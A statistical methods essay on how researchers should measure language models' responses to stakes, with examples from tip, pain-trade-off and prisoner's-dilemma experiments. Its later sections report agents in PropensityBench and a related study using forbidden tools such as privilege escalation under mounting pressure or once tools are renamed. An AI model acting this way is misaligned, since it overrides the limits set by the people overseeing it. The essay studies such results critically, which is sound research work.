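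In other fields, slopes sometimes vary much less than levels. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, a tutorial for planning psychology experiments, works through an example with many participants and test items. The variance between items is 1,900 for overall level but only 19.9 for the size of the effect under study, so the standard deviation is about ten times as large for level as for effect. If prompt templates behaved like this, large differences in level between them would add little error to an estimated slope. The invented pump templates behave quite differently, and a researcher can only find out which case applies by estimating slopes for several templates.

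### More runs or more templates

An example with invented values shows how much these terms can matter. Suppose the true rate is about 30 percent, the slope deviations have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points per step, and the cell effects have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The stake-phrase effects are zero for now.

If a researcher runs one template 100 times at each of the five tips, the variance of the slope is 0.03² + (0.05² + 0.21/100)/10 = 0.00136, so the standard error is about 0.037, or 3.7 points per step. Counting only sampling noise would give a standard error of 0.0145, or about 1.5 points. Unlimited runs of the same template would reduce the true standard error only to about 3.4 points.

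The same 500 runs give a much better estimate when the researcher spreads them over more templates:

| Templates | Runs per cell | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.7 points |
| 5 | 20 | 2.1 points |
| 20 | 5 | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5 points |

The sampling noise in the average slope depends only on the total number of runs, which is the same in every row. Spreading those runs over more templates therefore reduces the wording error without adding sampling noise, even though five runs per cell measure any single rate very badly. After about twenty templates there is little wording error left to remove, and good templates take work to write, so the best number of templates depends on how much the slopes vary.

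The gap between 1.5 and 3.7 points can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the tip has no effect on average over all templates. A researcher who tests one template and counts only sampling noise will call any slope above 2.8 points per step, in either direction, significant at the 5 percent level. Slopes that large occur 44 percent of the time. With 1,000 runs per cell, the threshold falls to 0.9 points and false findings occur 79 percent of the time. In most of these cases the template does have a slope, and the extra runs measure it precisely, but the researcher is wrong to present it as the model's response to tips in general.

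The four-level pump experiment described earlier, with rates of 20, 27, 36 and 41 percent, has a slope of 7.2 percentage points per step. If the standard error includes only sampling noise, the slope is 3.5 standard errors from zero, which looks like very strong evidence. Including the wording variances assumed here reduces this to 1.7 standard errors, which would not pass the usual threshold.

Messing found the same problem in real data. In two applications, rating the safety of responses and rating political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than those that included every measured source of variation. In data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, the usual 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew.

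However, wording was not always the main source of variance in Messing's results. In the safety ratings, the choice of judge accounted for 44 percent of the variance of the average score, and the main effect of prompt wording for less than half a percent. On the MMLU exam, all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7 percent. Wording may matter more in an experiment with one scenario than in these averages over many questions, but a researcher shouldn't assume that it is the largest source of error without measuring the others.

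Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, used ten real models to test how best to divide a budget. They had each model play up to 100 shoppers with different ages, jobs and incomes, and asked each shopper whether they wanted to buy sneakers or boots. Each product had many equivalent wordings, such as "I want to buy boots" and "I'm in the market for a new pair of boots". They then measured power, the probability that their test detects a difference between the two products.

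With 50 shoppers played by Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model, five wordings with five repeats each gave a statistical power of 49 percent. Quadrupling the repeats left power at 49 percent, while quadrupling the wordings raised it to 100 percent. For the 8-billion-parameter model, power started at 16 percent, stayed there with four times the repeats, and rose to 67 percent with four times the wordings. Excluding models that almost always gave the same answer, more wordings helped nearly every model.

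Part of the gain from extra wordings comes from the test that Helm and Priebe used. It compares the observed result with the results obtained by reversing the sign of the difference between products for some of the wordings. Five wordings allow only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, and an exact version of the test could never reach the 5 percent level. This limit exaggerates the advantage of twenty wordings over five. It does not explain why extra repeats failed to help, because that comparison used five wordings throughout.

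With few runs per cell, the template slopes look more different than they are. In the invented case, five runs per cell would give the measured template slopes a standard deviation of 7.3 points, although the true slopes have a standard deviation of 3. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34 percent of the variance in output to repeated sampling from the same model, and warns that studies that run each prompt once may attribute this variance to the prompt. A researcher can subtract the expected sampling variance from the observed variance, or run a few templates many times to see how much they differ.

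Adding templates does not reduce the error from stake-phrase effects. If these effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, they add 0.05²/10 to the variance of the slope. This raises the standard error for twenty templates from 1.6 to 2.3 points, and even unlimited templates and runs would not bring it below 1.6.

Helm and Priebe found a similar limit with their simulated shoppers. Depending on the model, between 9 and 48 percent of the variance due to wording was common to all the shoppers, so adding shoppers could not average it away. To see how this affects a standard test, they split fifty wordings of the sneaker message into two halves and compared the halves as if they described different products. The sign test, which counts how many shoppers prefer each side, should have shown a difference about 5 percent of the time. With 50 shoppers it did so more than half the time for most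 models, and generally less often with 10. In an incentive experiment, templates take the place of shoppers, and a stake phrase used in every template can shift the responses to all of them in the same direction.

### How often a monotonic order arises by chance

People tend to find a rate that rises at every step convincing, perhaps more than they should. If the tip has no effect and the K levels are exchangeable, all K! (K × (K−1) × … × 1) orders of their rates are equally likely, so the probability that the rate rises at every step is 1/K!. *Optimal group sizes for testing group mean differences using the Bayes factor* uses this as the prior probability of a particular order of K group means. *Evaluating Manifest Monotonicity Using Bayes Factors* applies the same reasoning to success rates, which are closer to the percentages in an incentive experiment.

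Measured responses at four levels of stakes can fall in 24 possible orders. If stakes have no effect and wording differences make every order equally likely, the probability of a steady rise is 1 in 24. If the researcher would have reported a steady fall just as readily, the probability of finding one or the other is 1 in 12. That probability is 1 in 3 with three levels and 1 in 60 with five.

Testing many models makes a monotonic result much more likely to appear by chance. If none of ten independent models responds to tip size, the probability that at least one shows a monotonic order across four tips is 1 − (11/12)^10, or about 58 percent. With five tips it drops to about 15 percent, which is one reason to prefer the design of Polachek and his co-authors, who tested ten models at five stakes. Readers can't correct for this if a paper prints only the monotonic curve.

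These probabilities are too low for most real experiments. A monotonic relation can stay flat, so the response of a model that signs no certificates at any tip counts as monotonic. Slope deviations also make the levels non-exchangeable, because a template with its own slope tends to produce a steady rise or fall even if the average slope over all templates is zero.

Models tested on the same prompts are also not fully independent. If "$10,000" raises the rate in several models because they learned from similar text, they may all show the same upward trend, and ten matching curves will be weaker evidence than they appear. The order of the rates also doesn't show how much they differ, since rates of 30.1, 30.2, 30.3 and 30.4 percent rise at every step. A researcher has to compare the slope with its full standard error, as formal trend tests do.

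### Tips and accuracy in older models

*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) allows a rough comparison between a response to stakes and the effect of other small edits to a prompt. A social media post had claimed that language models give better answers when the user offers a tip. Salinas and Morstatter tested this claim on the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2 between December 2023 and January 2024. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly useful as an example of method.

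The models answered 11,000 questions from 11 tasks, such as judging grammar, detecting sarcasm and solving arithmetic problems. For each tip, the researchers added one sentence to the prompt: "I'm going to tip $1 for a perfect response!", or the same with $10, $100 or $1000. In other versions they opened with "Hello.", "Hello!" or "Howdy!", ended with "Thank you", or rephrased the question as a command. These five edits offer no reward, so they give an idea of how far accuracy moves when the incentive stays the same. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the slope in points per tenfold increase in the tip:

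| Model | $1 | $10 | $100 | $1000 | Slope | Range under the five other edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 52.6 | 50.6 | 47.8 | −1.5 | 39.7 to 49.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 57.9 | 56.1 | 54.0 | 52.0 | −2.0 | 54.4 to 56.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.1 | 61.0 | 59.0 | 56.9 | −1.8 | 62.6 to 64.4 |
| ChatGPT | 78.2 | 78.3 | 78.2 | 78.1 | −0.04 | 78.0 to 78.3 |

On Llama-2-70B, accuracy fell at every step, by 5.2 points in total, but varied by only 1.8 points across the five other edits. The 13B model showed the same pattern, with a fall of 5.9 points against a range of 2.1. On the 7B model, accuracy rose slightly and then fell, varying by 4.8 points across tips, about half the 9.7-point range under the other edits. ChatGPT's accuracy hardly changed under either kind of edit.

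Sampling noise cannot explain the fall on the 70B model. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so the model always chose its most probable next word. The choice of questions still adds some error, but with 11,000 questions the difference between the $1 and $1000 results has a standard error of at most about 0.7 points.

Changing "$1" to "$1000" is a small edit, and the five other edits show roughly how much small edits affect each model. On the 70B model, the effects of those five edits have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If stake phrases and cell effects together vary by the same amount, the variance formula gives the slope a standard error of 0.8/√5, or about 0.35, because S is 5 for four levels. The slope is then five standard errors from zero. The same calculation gives nearly five for the 13B model and less than one for both the 7B model and ChatGPT. Five edits are too few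 to estimate a standard deviation precisely, but the difference between the two larger Llama models and the other two models is clear.

These slopes have the wrong sign for a reward-seeking model. The tip sentence offers money for a perfect response, so such a model should get more questions right as the tip grows, or at least no fewer. On Llama-2-70B, every tip gave lower accuracy than the original prompt's 65.0 percent. A large tip may make the prompt less like the ordinary questions that the model learned to answer well. Whatever the cause, a model's response to stakes can be monotonic and larger than the effect of other edits even if the model is not pursuing the reward.

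The experiment also shows why a comparison between no tip and some tip is harder to interpret than one between two tips. Llama-2-7B scored 35.3 percent when the prompt ended with "I won't tip by the way" and 52.0 percent when it offered a $1 tip. Only the second prompt asks for a perfect response, so the wording changed along with the stake, and the rise of almost 17 points may have little to do with the dollar.

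ChatGPT's individual answers changed much more than its accuracy suggests. Compared with the original prompt, offering a $1000 tip changed 827 of its 11,000 answers, opening with "Hello." changed 744, and rephrasing the question as a command changed 940. Because a greeting changed almost as many answers as the large tip, the 827 changes alone are not good evidence that ChatGPT was responding to money.

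ChatGPT's answers did depend on the size of the tip in one respect. Salinas and Morstatter mapped the prompts so that those producing similar answers lie close together, and the larger the tip, the further its point lay from the one for "I won't tip". Four tips would fall into that order by chance one time in 24, and the researchers had not predicted it. Even if the pattern is real, the answers changed with the amount without becoming more accurate.

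Summaries of the experiment tend to oversimplify it. Salinas and Morstatter write that a $1000 tip lowered accuracy on every model compared with smaller tips, but ChatGPT's drop from $1 to $1000 is 0.1 points, or about 11 questions. Cohen (2024) reported in *To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question*, an article from the researchers' university, that tips of any size made no substantial difference. That is true of ChatGPT but not of the Llama models.

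The average over 11 tasks also hides large differences between tasks. On Llama-2-70B, three tasks account for about two-thirds of the fall. Accuracy dropped by 15 points between the $1 and $1000 tips on choosing a plausible cause or effect, and by 12 points each on detecting humour and on judging a tweet's stance. On the cause-and-effect task, the five other edits moved accuracy by only 2 points, so the tip clearly had an effect beyond that of a wording change. On the other two tasks, those edits moved accuracy by at least as much as the tip did. Adding "Thank you" raised accuracy at detecting humour from 42 to 59 percent. Accuracy at judging a tweet's stance was 48 percent with "Hello!" and 40 percent with "Hello."

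The experiment's main weakness is that it used the same tip sentence for all four amounts. ChatGPT is a partial exception, because the researchers repeated its test without requesting a particular output format, and its accuracy again stayed flat. The Llama models were tested with one tip sentence in one template, so var(b) cannot be estimated for them, and the calculation for the 70B model left it out. If slopes varied between tip sentences with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points per tenfold increase, the result would shrink from five standard errors to two.

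## When changing the stakes also changes the wording

Because a researcher can raise a stake only by changing the text, each stake level has its own wording, with its own length and associations. In the tip experiment by Salinas and Morstatter, only a numeral changed. Other experiments state the stake in a word, such as "mild" or "intense", or in a whole message about a missed deadline, so their levels differ in much more than a numeral.

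In the variance formula, these differences belong to the stake-phrase term, which adding templates does not reduce. In an experiment that described pain to language models, a single word reversed the response to stakes. In another that put agents under increasing pressure, the stake rose together with several other factors that could have caused the same behaviour.

### Pain on two scales

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, borrowed a method from animal research to test whether language models would weigh described pain against points in a game. Hermit crabs given electric shocks abandon a poor shell at about 15 volts on average, but a good one at about 17.7 volts, so they seem to weigh the shock against the quality of the shell.

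In the game's only move, the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. The prompt sets the goal of getting as many points as possible. In the pain version, picking 3 also brings a momentary feeling of pain, which the model can avoid by giving up one point. When the prompt didn't mention pain, all nine models picked 3 in all 50 runs.

Keeling and colleagues described the pain on two scales. The numeric scale ran from 1 to 10, and the prompt defined 0 as no pain and 10 as the worst pain imaginable. The verbal scale had eight steps: extremely mild, very mild, mild, moderate, intense, very intense, extremely intense and excruciating. They used one template for each scale and tested each model 50 times at every level.

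The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the log odds of picking 3 change with each step up in pain. GPT-4o's coefficient of −1.61 on the numeric scale, for example, means that each step multiplied the odds by about 0.2. The table gives the coefficient where a model responded to the intensity of the pain, and describes the behaviour where it did not:

| Model | Numeric scale | Verbal scale |
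|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.79 | Clear switch, no finite coefficient |
| GPT-4o | −1.61 | −0.76 |
| Command R+ | −1.46 | −0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.18 | Always avoided pain |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.86 | Always took the points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.11 | No significant trend |
| Claude 3 Opus | Always avoided pain | Avoided pain or refused to play, except once |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Always avoided pain | Always avoided pain |
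| PaLM 2 | Always avoided pain | Avoided pain, except once |

Six of the nine models responded to intensity on the numeric scale, but only three of those six did so on the verbal scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched so sharply on the verbal scale that its coefficient has no finite estimate. It took the points in every run up to "mild" and avoided the pain in every run from "intense" upwards, so a steeper curve always fits the data better.

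The verbal scale had opposite effects on two of the models whose choices stopped varying with the pain level, so words don't simply make pain sound worse, or milder, to every model than numbers do. GPT-4o mini avoided the pain in all 400 verbal runs, although it had accepted it in 14 of 50 runs at level 1 of the numeric scale. Llama 3.1 405B took the points in all 400 verbal runs, although it had avoided the pain in 16 of 50 runs at level 10 of the numeric scale. A researcher who tested only the numeric scale would conclude that both models respond to how bad the pain is, while testing only the verbal scale would suggest that neither does.

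GPT-4o responded to pain on both the numerical and verbal scales, but at very different points. It avoided level 1 pain in 2 of 50 runs and "extremely mild" pain in 45 of 50, though most people would say the two labels describe about the same amount of pain.

Keeling and colleagues do not compare effect sizes between scales because the scales have different numbers of steps. One can still compare whether a model responds at all, but the two templates differ in more than the stake phrase. The numeric prompt explains its scale, so it mentions the worst pain imaginable even when the pain is only at level 1. The verbal prompt has no such explanation, which may account for part of the difference in responses.

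### Reversals at the strongest word

On the verbal scale, Cohere's Command R+ nearly always took the points at pain levels up to and including "intense". It avoided the pain in 45 of 50 runs at "very intense" and in 49 at "extremely intense", but at "excruciating" it took the points again in 49 of 50 runs. On the numeric scale it avoided the worst pain imaginable in all 50 runs, so the reversal came with the word rather than the amount of pain.

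The regression coefficient does not show this, because a logistic curve with a single term for intensity can only rise or only fall. Command R+ still got a highly significant coefficient of −0.55, so anyone who read only the coefficient would think the response changed steadily with intensity.

Claude 3 Opus's refusals followed a similar pattern. It refused to play in 1 of 50 runs at "intense", 7 at "very intense" and 38 at "extremely intense" (76 percent, although the paper's text gives 78), but in only 4 (8 percent) at "excruciating". The regression misses this rise and fall as well, because it groups refusals with choices of 1 or 2. Opus hardly ever picked 3, so its behaviour was almost constant by that measure.

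Keeling and colleagues think the models did not register the intended ranking of the words. They also suggest that Opus's safety training led it to treat the prompt about extremely intense pain as dangerous. Under either explanation, the size of the penalty did not cause the reversal.

A second experiment attached pleasure to option 2, so that a model had to give up a point to get it. The verbal scale was the same except that "exhilarating" replaced "excruciating" at the top. Between "extremely intense" and "exhilarating", the number of runs in which the model chose pleasure fell from 50 to 23 for GPT-4o, from 50 to 41 for Command R+ and from 50 to 47 for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3 Opus's refusals fell from 50 to 17. The counts fell at the same word for all four models, which came from three companies, so the word is the most likely cause. "Exhilarating" may not mean more pleasure than "extremely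 intense", since it describes a kind of pleasure rather than an amount.

Numerals are safer but still carry some risk. On the numeric pleasure scale, Command R+ chose pleasure in 29 of 50 runs at level 1 and in only 12 at level 2, a gap too large to be sampling noise. A possible reason is that the prompt describes the pleasure as "ranked" 1, which can also mean first place.

Keeling and colleagues argue that inconsistency between scales does not show that a model lacks a detailed representation of pain and pleasure. A model could have one and use it only under some prompts, and they expect the switching point to move when the prompt changes. This is a fair defence of their claim that some models represent how strongly pain motivates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the points in all 50 runs at level 2, in 15 at level 3 and in none at level 4, and it is hard to see what else about those numerals could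 produce such a switch. But incentive experiments are usually used to support the broader claim that a model responds to stakes, and a response that vanishes when words replace numbers does not support that claim.

### Later versions of the game

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, kept the game but replaced pain and pleasure with things that could plausibly matter to an AI system, such as shutdown, deletion, free time or less computing hardware. They worried that models rely on the everyday associations of words, and so might treat "extremely mild" pain as severe because of the word "extremely". Command R+'s earlier results are consistent with this. It avoided "extremely mild" pain in 5 runs and "mild" pain in none.

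Mikaelson and her co-authors stated every stake on a scale from 0 to 10, so only a number changed between levels. Level 0 is a control. The prompt still mentions deletion, for instance, but sets its level to zero, so a model that gives up points anyway is reacting to the word.

Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models with six kinds of stake, giving 48 combinations. In 23 of them, the model's choice changed significantly with the level of the stake, compared with the two or three expected by chance. When they also considered the size of the change and how cleanly the model switched, only five combinations looked like coherent preferences (the paper's introduction gives a percentage that amounts to four). Another 26 showed no detectable trade-off. Each kind of stake had only one template, so even the five coherent cases may depend on the template's wording.

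Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, reran the original prompts on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. The model avoided the pain almost every time on both scales, while its choices about pleasure again varied with the scale. They also found that a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish pain prompts from pleasure prompts using the model's internal activity in the first layers. This result is less impressive given that the prompts contain the words "pain" and "pleasure", and that classifiers that only counted words and word pairs also picked up much of the information.

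In a more informative test, adding the average difference between pleasure and pain activity to the model's internal state shifted its preference between options 2 and 3. This is evidence that the model uses that difference when it chooses. But in this game pain always goes with option 3 and pleasure with option 2, so the difference may partly encode which digit the prompt has just singled out.

*AI Wellbeing* (2026) is more optimistic about such measures. It measures what AI systems treat as good or bad for them in several independent ways, and finds that the measures agree more as models get larger. If larger models also respond more consistently to differently worded stakes, some of the problems in Keeling and colleagues' data may be specific to 2024 models. But agreement between measures doesn't establish agreement between wordings of one measure, so testing this would require repeating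 the original two-scale comparison on current models.

### Twelve rising messages

An agent's stakes usually come from a situation rather than one word. In PropensityBench, a test by Sehwag and colleagues, a safe tool always fails and a forbidden tool works. The test builds up the stakes over a long conversation. The agent first gets its task with no pressure. If it doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to twelve messages, each designed to be more pressing than the last.

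The messages come in six kinds: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent itself, offers of power, and assurances that nobody is watching. Each kind combines five factors. For time, these include the consequences of delay, how often someone checks on progress, and the deadline, which ranges from more than six months away to less than an hour. The sender also changes, from automated notifications at the low end to executives or board members at the top.

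At each level the agent has up to twelve turns to write or call tools. When the safe tool fails, the agent learns that the system behind the tool is at fault, not its own request. The next message arrives if the agent gives up, and the run ends if it calls the forbidden tool. The main score is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent called the forbidden tool at any point, averaged over four risk areas, including cybersecurity.

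Averaged over twelve models, this score rose from 18.6 percent with no pressure to 46.9 percent after all the messages. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that pressure badly weakens safety training. Their graphs show that the score rose with every level of pressure, quickly for some models and slowly for others.

### Cumulative curves and hazards

The climb is partly a result of how the score works. It counts every run that has failed so far, so the curve can rise or stay flat but can never fall. Suppose pressure has no effect and an agent has a 10 percent chance of using the forbidden tool at each level. After one level 10 percent of runs have failed, after two 19 percent, and after twelve

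1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72, or 72 percent.

The curve would look like a strong response to pressure, even though the agent was no more likely to fail at the last message than at the first.

A better measure is the hazard, a term from the statistics of survival. For each level it is

hazard = new violations at this level / runs still going at the start of this level.

In the example the hazard is 10 percent throughout, which correctly shows no response. If pressure matters, the hazard should rise with the level.

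The published scores allow a rough check. The fourth column below shows the total that would result if the rate without pressure simply repeated at all 13 levels, the unpressured one and the twelve messages. The last column shows the constant hazard per message that would lead from the first score to the second:

| Model | No pressure | After twelve messages | Expected if the first rate repeated | Average hazard per message |
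|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | nearly 100% | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% | 0.8% |
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% | 0.7% |

GPT-4o's score rose almost tenfold, but 13 repetitions of its original 4.7 percent chance of failure would produce nearly the same total. Its failures came at level 5.8 on average, close to the level of about 5.3 expected from a constant hazard. Of the twelve models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash had an average hazard clearly above its rate without pressure. Its failures came at level 2.3 on average, so most of the effect came early and not from the strongest messages.

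This does not show that pressure had no effect on the others, because the runs that survive to later levels are not a random sample. If an agent failed 40 percent of the time at every level in half the scenarios and 2 percent of the time in the other half, the hazard would start at 21 percent and fall to 5 percent by the sixth level. The fall would happen because the high-risk scenarios drop out quickly, even though nothing had changed within any scenario. This decline could hide a real effect of pressure. Such dropout probably explains some of the fall for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed in more than a third of scenarios before any pressure was applied.

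Sehwag and colleagues have one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on the cumulative score. Many forbidden calls, including more than 90 percent of GPT-4o's, came immediately after a pressure message, so the messages seem to prompt the decision. But GPT-4o also gave up at about half of all levels, and after giving up, it could next act only right after a new message. And if every message prompts a new decision, failures would accumulate whether or not the later messages push harder.

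Ending the run at the first violation also hides any later reversal. If Keeling and colleagues had stopped each run of the verbal pain scale as soon as the model avoided the pain, no run of Command R+ would have reached "excruciating", and they would not have seen the model go back to taking the points.

### What else rises with the pressure

Even a rising hazard would not show that agents respond to the stakes. By the twelfth message, an agent has typically seen the safe tool fail repeatedly, has a much longer conversation in its context, and is hearing from someone far more senior. Any of these could make it more likely to use the forbidden tool. Trying another route after many failures is ordinary problem-solving, and the agent may take an order from a board member as permission. The five ingredients of each message also escalate together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of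 a closer deadline from that of a higher cost of delay.

The six kinds of pressure had broadly similar effects, although their medians differed. Sehwag and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the pressures exploit a general weakness in how models make decisions. One would also expect it if much of the effect came from the broken tool, the growing conversation and the increasingly senior senders, which all six share. An agent that wanted power, for example, should respond more to offers of authority than to a shortage of memory.

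*Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026) distinguishes pressure that a researcher writes into a prompt, for example by calling a task urgent, from pressure that builds up as an agent's attempts fail and its resources run out. It describes the second kind as the work still required divided by the capacity left. The formula is conceptual and the paper doesn't compute it, but it implies that violations could become more likely over a run even if the wording of the messages never changed.

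Jiang and colleagues gave agents tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, such as an urgent trip with a ban on flying. Between low and high pressure, the share of rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 0.71 to 0.55, while its success at the task rose from 0.61 to 0.69. The agent got more done by breaking more rules, which fits a response to incentives, but the blocked route and the urgent wording may both have contributed. Separating their effects would take control runs in which the tool keeps failing while the messages stay neutral.

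### Renaming the forbidden tool

Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools harmless names but kept the pressure the same. In one case, they changed "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode", and used the new name in the instruction prohibiting the tool as well.

For o4-mini, this produced the jump from 15.8 to 59.3 percent described earlier, but the effect differed greatly between models:

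| Model | Rise from no pressure to twelve messages | Further rise from harmless names |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 8 points | 44 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 points | 35 points |
| o3 | 8 points | 30 points |
| GPT-4o | 41 points | 15 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42 points | 5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74 points | 1 point |

The three models that had looked safest reacted several times more strongly to the tools' names than to twelve rounds of pressure. Scores varied by only about a point between repeated runs, so sampling noise can't account for this. How models rank on resisting pressure therefore depends heavily on what the tools are called. o4-mini scored 30 points lower than GPT-4o when the names were alarming, but the two were nearly level when the names were harmless.

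Sehwag and colleagues call this shallow alignment. In their view, the models react to alarming words such as "force" instead of reasoning about what the tool would do. When asked directly, the models acknowledged in more than 99 percent of cases that they were not allowed to use the forbidden tools. Since they knew the rule, on this reading only the absence of alarming words can explain why they broke it more often.

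But a name can also carry real information. Programmers name functions to tell others what they do. "Privilege escalation" is a standard term in computer security for gaining more access than one should have, whereas "direct log access mode" sounds like a feature somebody built and approved. An agent that reads the second name next to a stern warning has conflicting evidence about how serious the warning is, and a careful human employee might also hesitate less after reading that name.

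The second reading probably explains some of the effect, but it doesn't easily account for its size. The instructions had already identified the tool by its new name and spelled out the consequences, so an agent that took them seriously would learn little more from the name. The jump from 16 to 59 percent suggests that the explicit warning had surprisingly little effect on its own. To test this, researchers could ask the models how dangerous they think the tool is when it has a harmless name. If they rate it as just as dangerous and still use it more, the information in the name is not the reason.

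Part of the effect may be a reasonable response to a changed description, so treating all of it as wording variance would exaggerate the noise floor. Renaming raises the final total, but the main scores include a rate without pressure only for the alarming names. They therefore can't show whether renaming makes agents more responsive to pressure, which would change the slope, or just more willing to use the tool from the start, which would not.

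## Holding wording constant and adding neutral edits

A researcher can remove much of the wording error by writing one template and changing only the stake. Changing the stake also changes the wording, so the experiment still needs neutral edits for comparison.

### One template with one slot

The paragraph version of the pump prompt can serve as the template, with a single gap for the amount:

> If you send the signed certificate now, you will receive a tip of ____.

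Each prompt should offer one tip, always in the same place, and each run should start a new conversation. If a prompt contains several tips, the model may respond differently to the first than to the last, whatever their size.

The amounts should have the same length where possible. "$10,000" is a larger sum than "$10", but it is also longer, and the model may read it as more tokens. Testing $1,000, $9,000 and $10,000 can help separate the effect of size from the effect of length. The first two have the same length, so if signing becomes more common between them and then stays level at $10,000, length does not explain the increase. The last two are nearly the same sum but differ in length, so a jump between them would suggest that the model is reacting to how the number looks.

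The output instruction also has to be identical at every tip. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, asked GPT-4 which of two sets of items, such as countries, was more similar to a third set. Asking for an explanation reduced how often it picked the first option from 68 to 58 percent. The same request made GPT-3 pick the first option more often. Asking for reasons only at the largest tip may therefore itself change the signing rate.

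### Counterbalancing the options

Counterbalancing means using every order of the options equally often at each stake level. At each tip amount, half of the prompts would end with "SIGN or WAIT" and half with "WAIT or SIGN". If the options are labelled with letters, the letters should vary independently of the order, which makes four versions.

Brucks and Toubia varied order and labels in this way. In the version most users would probably write, GPT-4 chose the set labelled B, which also came first, 92 percent of the time. Averaging over all versions removed both biases, because every set appeared equally often in each position and under each label.

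Two simpler remedies did not work. Telling the model that the order and labels were random made no difference. Replacing the letters with symbols weakened GPT-4's preference for a particular label, but the model then picked the first option 73 percent of the time, up from 54 percent.

Averaging also can't restore sensitivity lost to a strong bias. Suppose a model picks the first option automatically in 80 percent of runs and considers the tip only in the rest. If a larger tip raises its signing rate in the remaining runs from 20 to 60 percent, the counterbalanced rate rises only from 44 to 52 percent. Researchers should therefore report the rate for each order as well as the average, since a large gap between them means the experiment may be missing most of the effect.

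### Ways to fill the slot

Using numerals for stakes lets a researcher vary their size without changing the rest of the sentence and makes it clear which stake is larger, although some numbers have associations of their own. Describing the size in words, such as "a small tip" and "a huge tip", is riskier because a model may not rank the words as the researcher does, as the pain experiments showed.

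A payoff table lists the result of every choice, including the payoff for waiting, which the pump prompt leaves out. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2025) added one to their prisoner's dilemma in *Homo-silicus* because models in early trials had not worked out the payoffs from the description. But several numbers in a table change at each level, and the table may make the scenario look like a textbook exercise.

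It is best to express each level in more than one way, for example as "$1,000", "1,000 US dollars" and "one thousand dollars". With m phrasings per level whose effects are independent, the stake-phrase term in the variance of the slope falls from var(u)/S to var(u)/(mS). In the earlier example, stake-phrase effects kept the standard error above 1.6 points per step however many templates the researcher added. Four phrasings would lower that limit to 0.8. The real gain will be smaller because all four name the same large sum and so share some of its associations. If a response appears with "$1,000" and disappears with "one thousand dollars", the numeral is a more likely cause than the amount.

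### Payoff-scaled prisoner's dilemmas

Multiplying every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same number is close to a fixed-slot design, except that several slots change together.

Huynh, Duy-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had pairs of agents play ten-round games and multiplied the penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10, so mutual cooperation gave each player a penalty of 0.2, 2 or 20. Native speakers translated the prompt into five languages, and three commercial models from 2024 played 1,800 games. A trained classifier matched each agent's moves to one of four strategies, including defecting in every round.

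The share of agents that always defected fell from about 39 percent at the lowest stakes to 18 percent at the highest. For GPT-4o it fell from 49 to 21 percent, while for Mistral Large it changed by only a few points. The researchers repeated the experiment on three small open models, with 30 rounds and six multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation peaked at multipliers of 1 and 10 and then levelled off or fell.

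Huynh and colleagues conclude that language affects strategy about as much as the choice of model does. Their figures also allow a rough comparison with the payoffs. The table shows differences in the share of agents that always defected, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Commercial models | Small open models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of 0.1 against 10 | 21 | 16 |
| Highest against lowest language | 8 | 24 |
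| Highest against lowest model | 12 | 15 |

The payoffs mattered more than the language for the commercial models but less for the open models, although the comparison is rough because the 16 points come from a stricter way of classifying strategies. The ranking of languages also varied. Vietnamese prompts produced constant defection least often in the open models, but nearly the most often in a separate set of games with four commercial models.

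Language also changed the response to stakes. Among the commercial models, cooperation varied with the payoffs most in French and least in Arabic, so a French-only experiment would have suggested a stronger response than an Arabic-only one. Results from one fixed template support claims only about that template, so a broader claim requires testing more templates.

The use of decimals may explain part of the result. At a multiplier of 0.1 the penalties include decimals, such as 0.2 and 0.6, while at 1 and 10 they are all whole numbers. Most of the change in behaviour happens at the switch from decimals to whole numbers. In a second analysis of all the commercial models' games, the share of constant defection was 48 percent at 0.1, 28 percent at 1 and 30 percent at 10. In the open models, English prompts produced constant defection in 26 to 29 percent of cases at the two decimal levels and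 in under 4 percent at 1 and 10. The response to incentives could still be real, because a penalty of 0.2 may be too small to matter. Rerunning the lowest level with whole numbers would help separate the two explanations.

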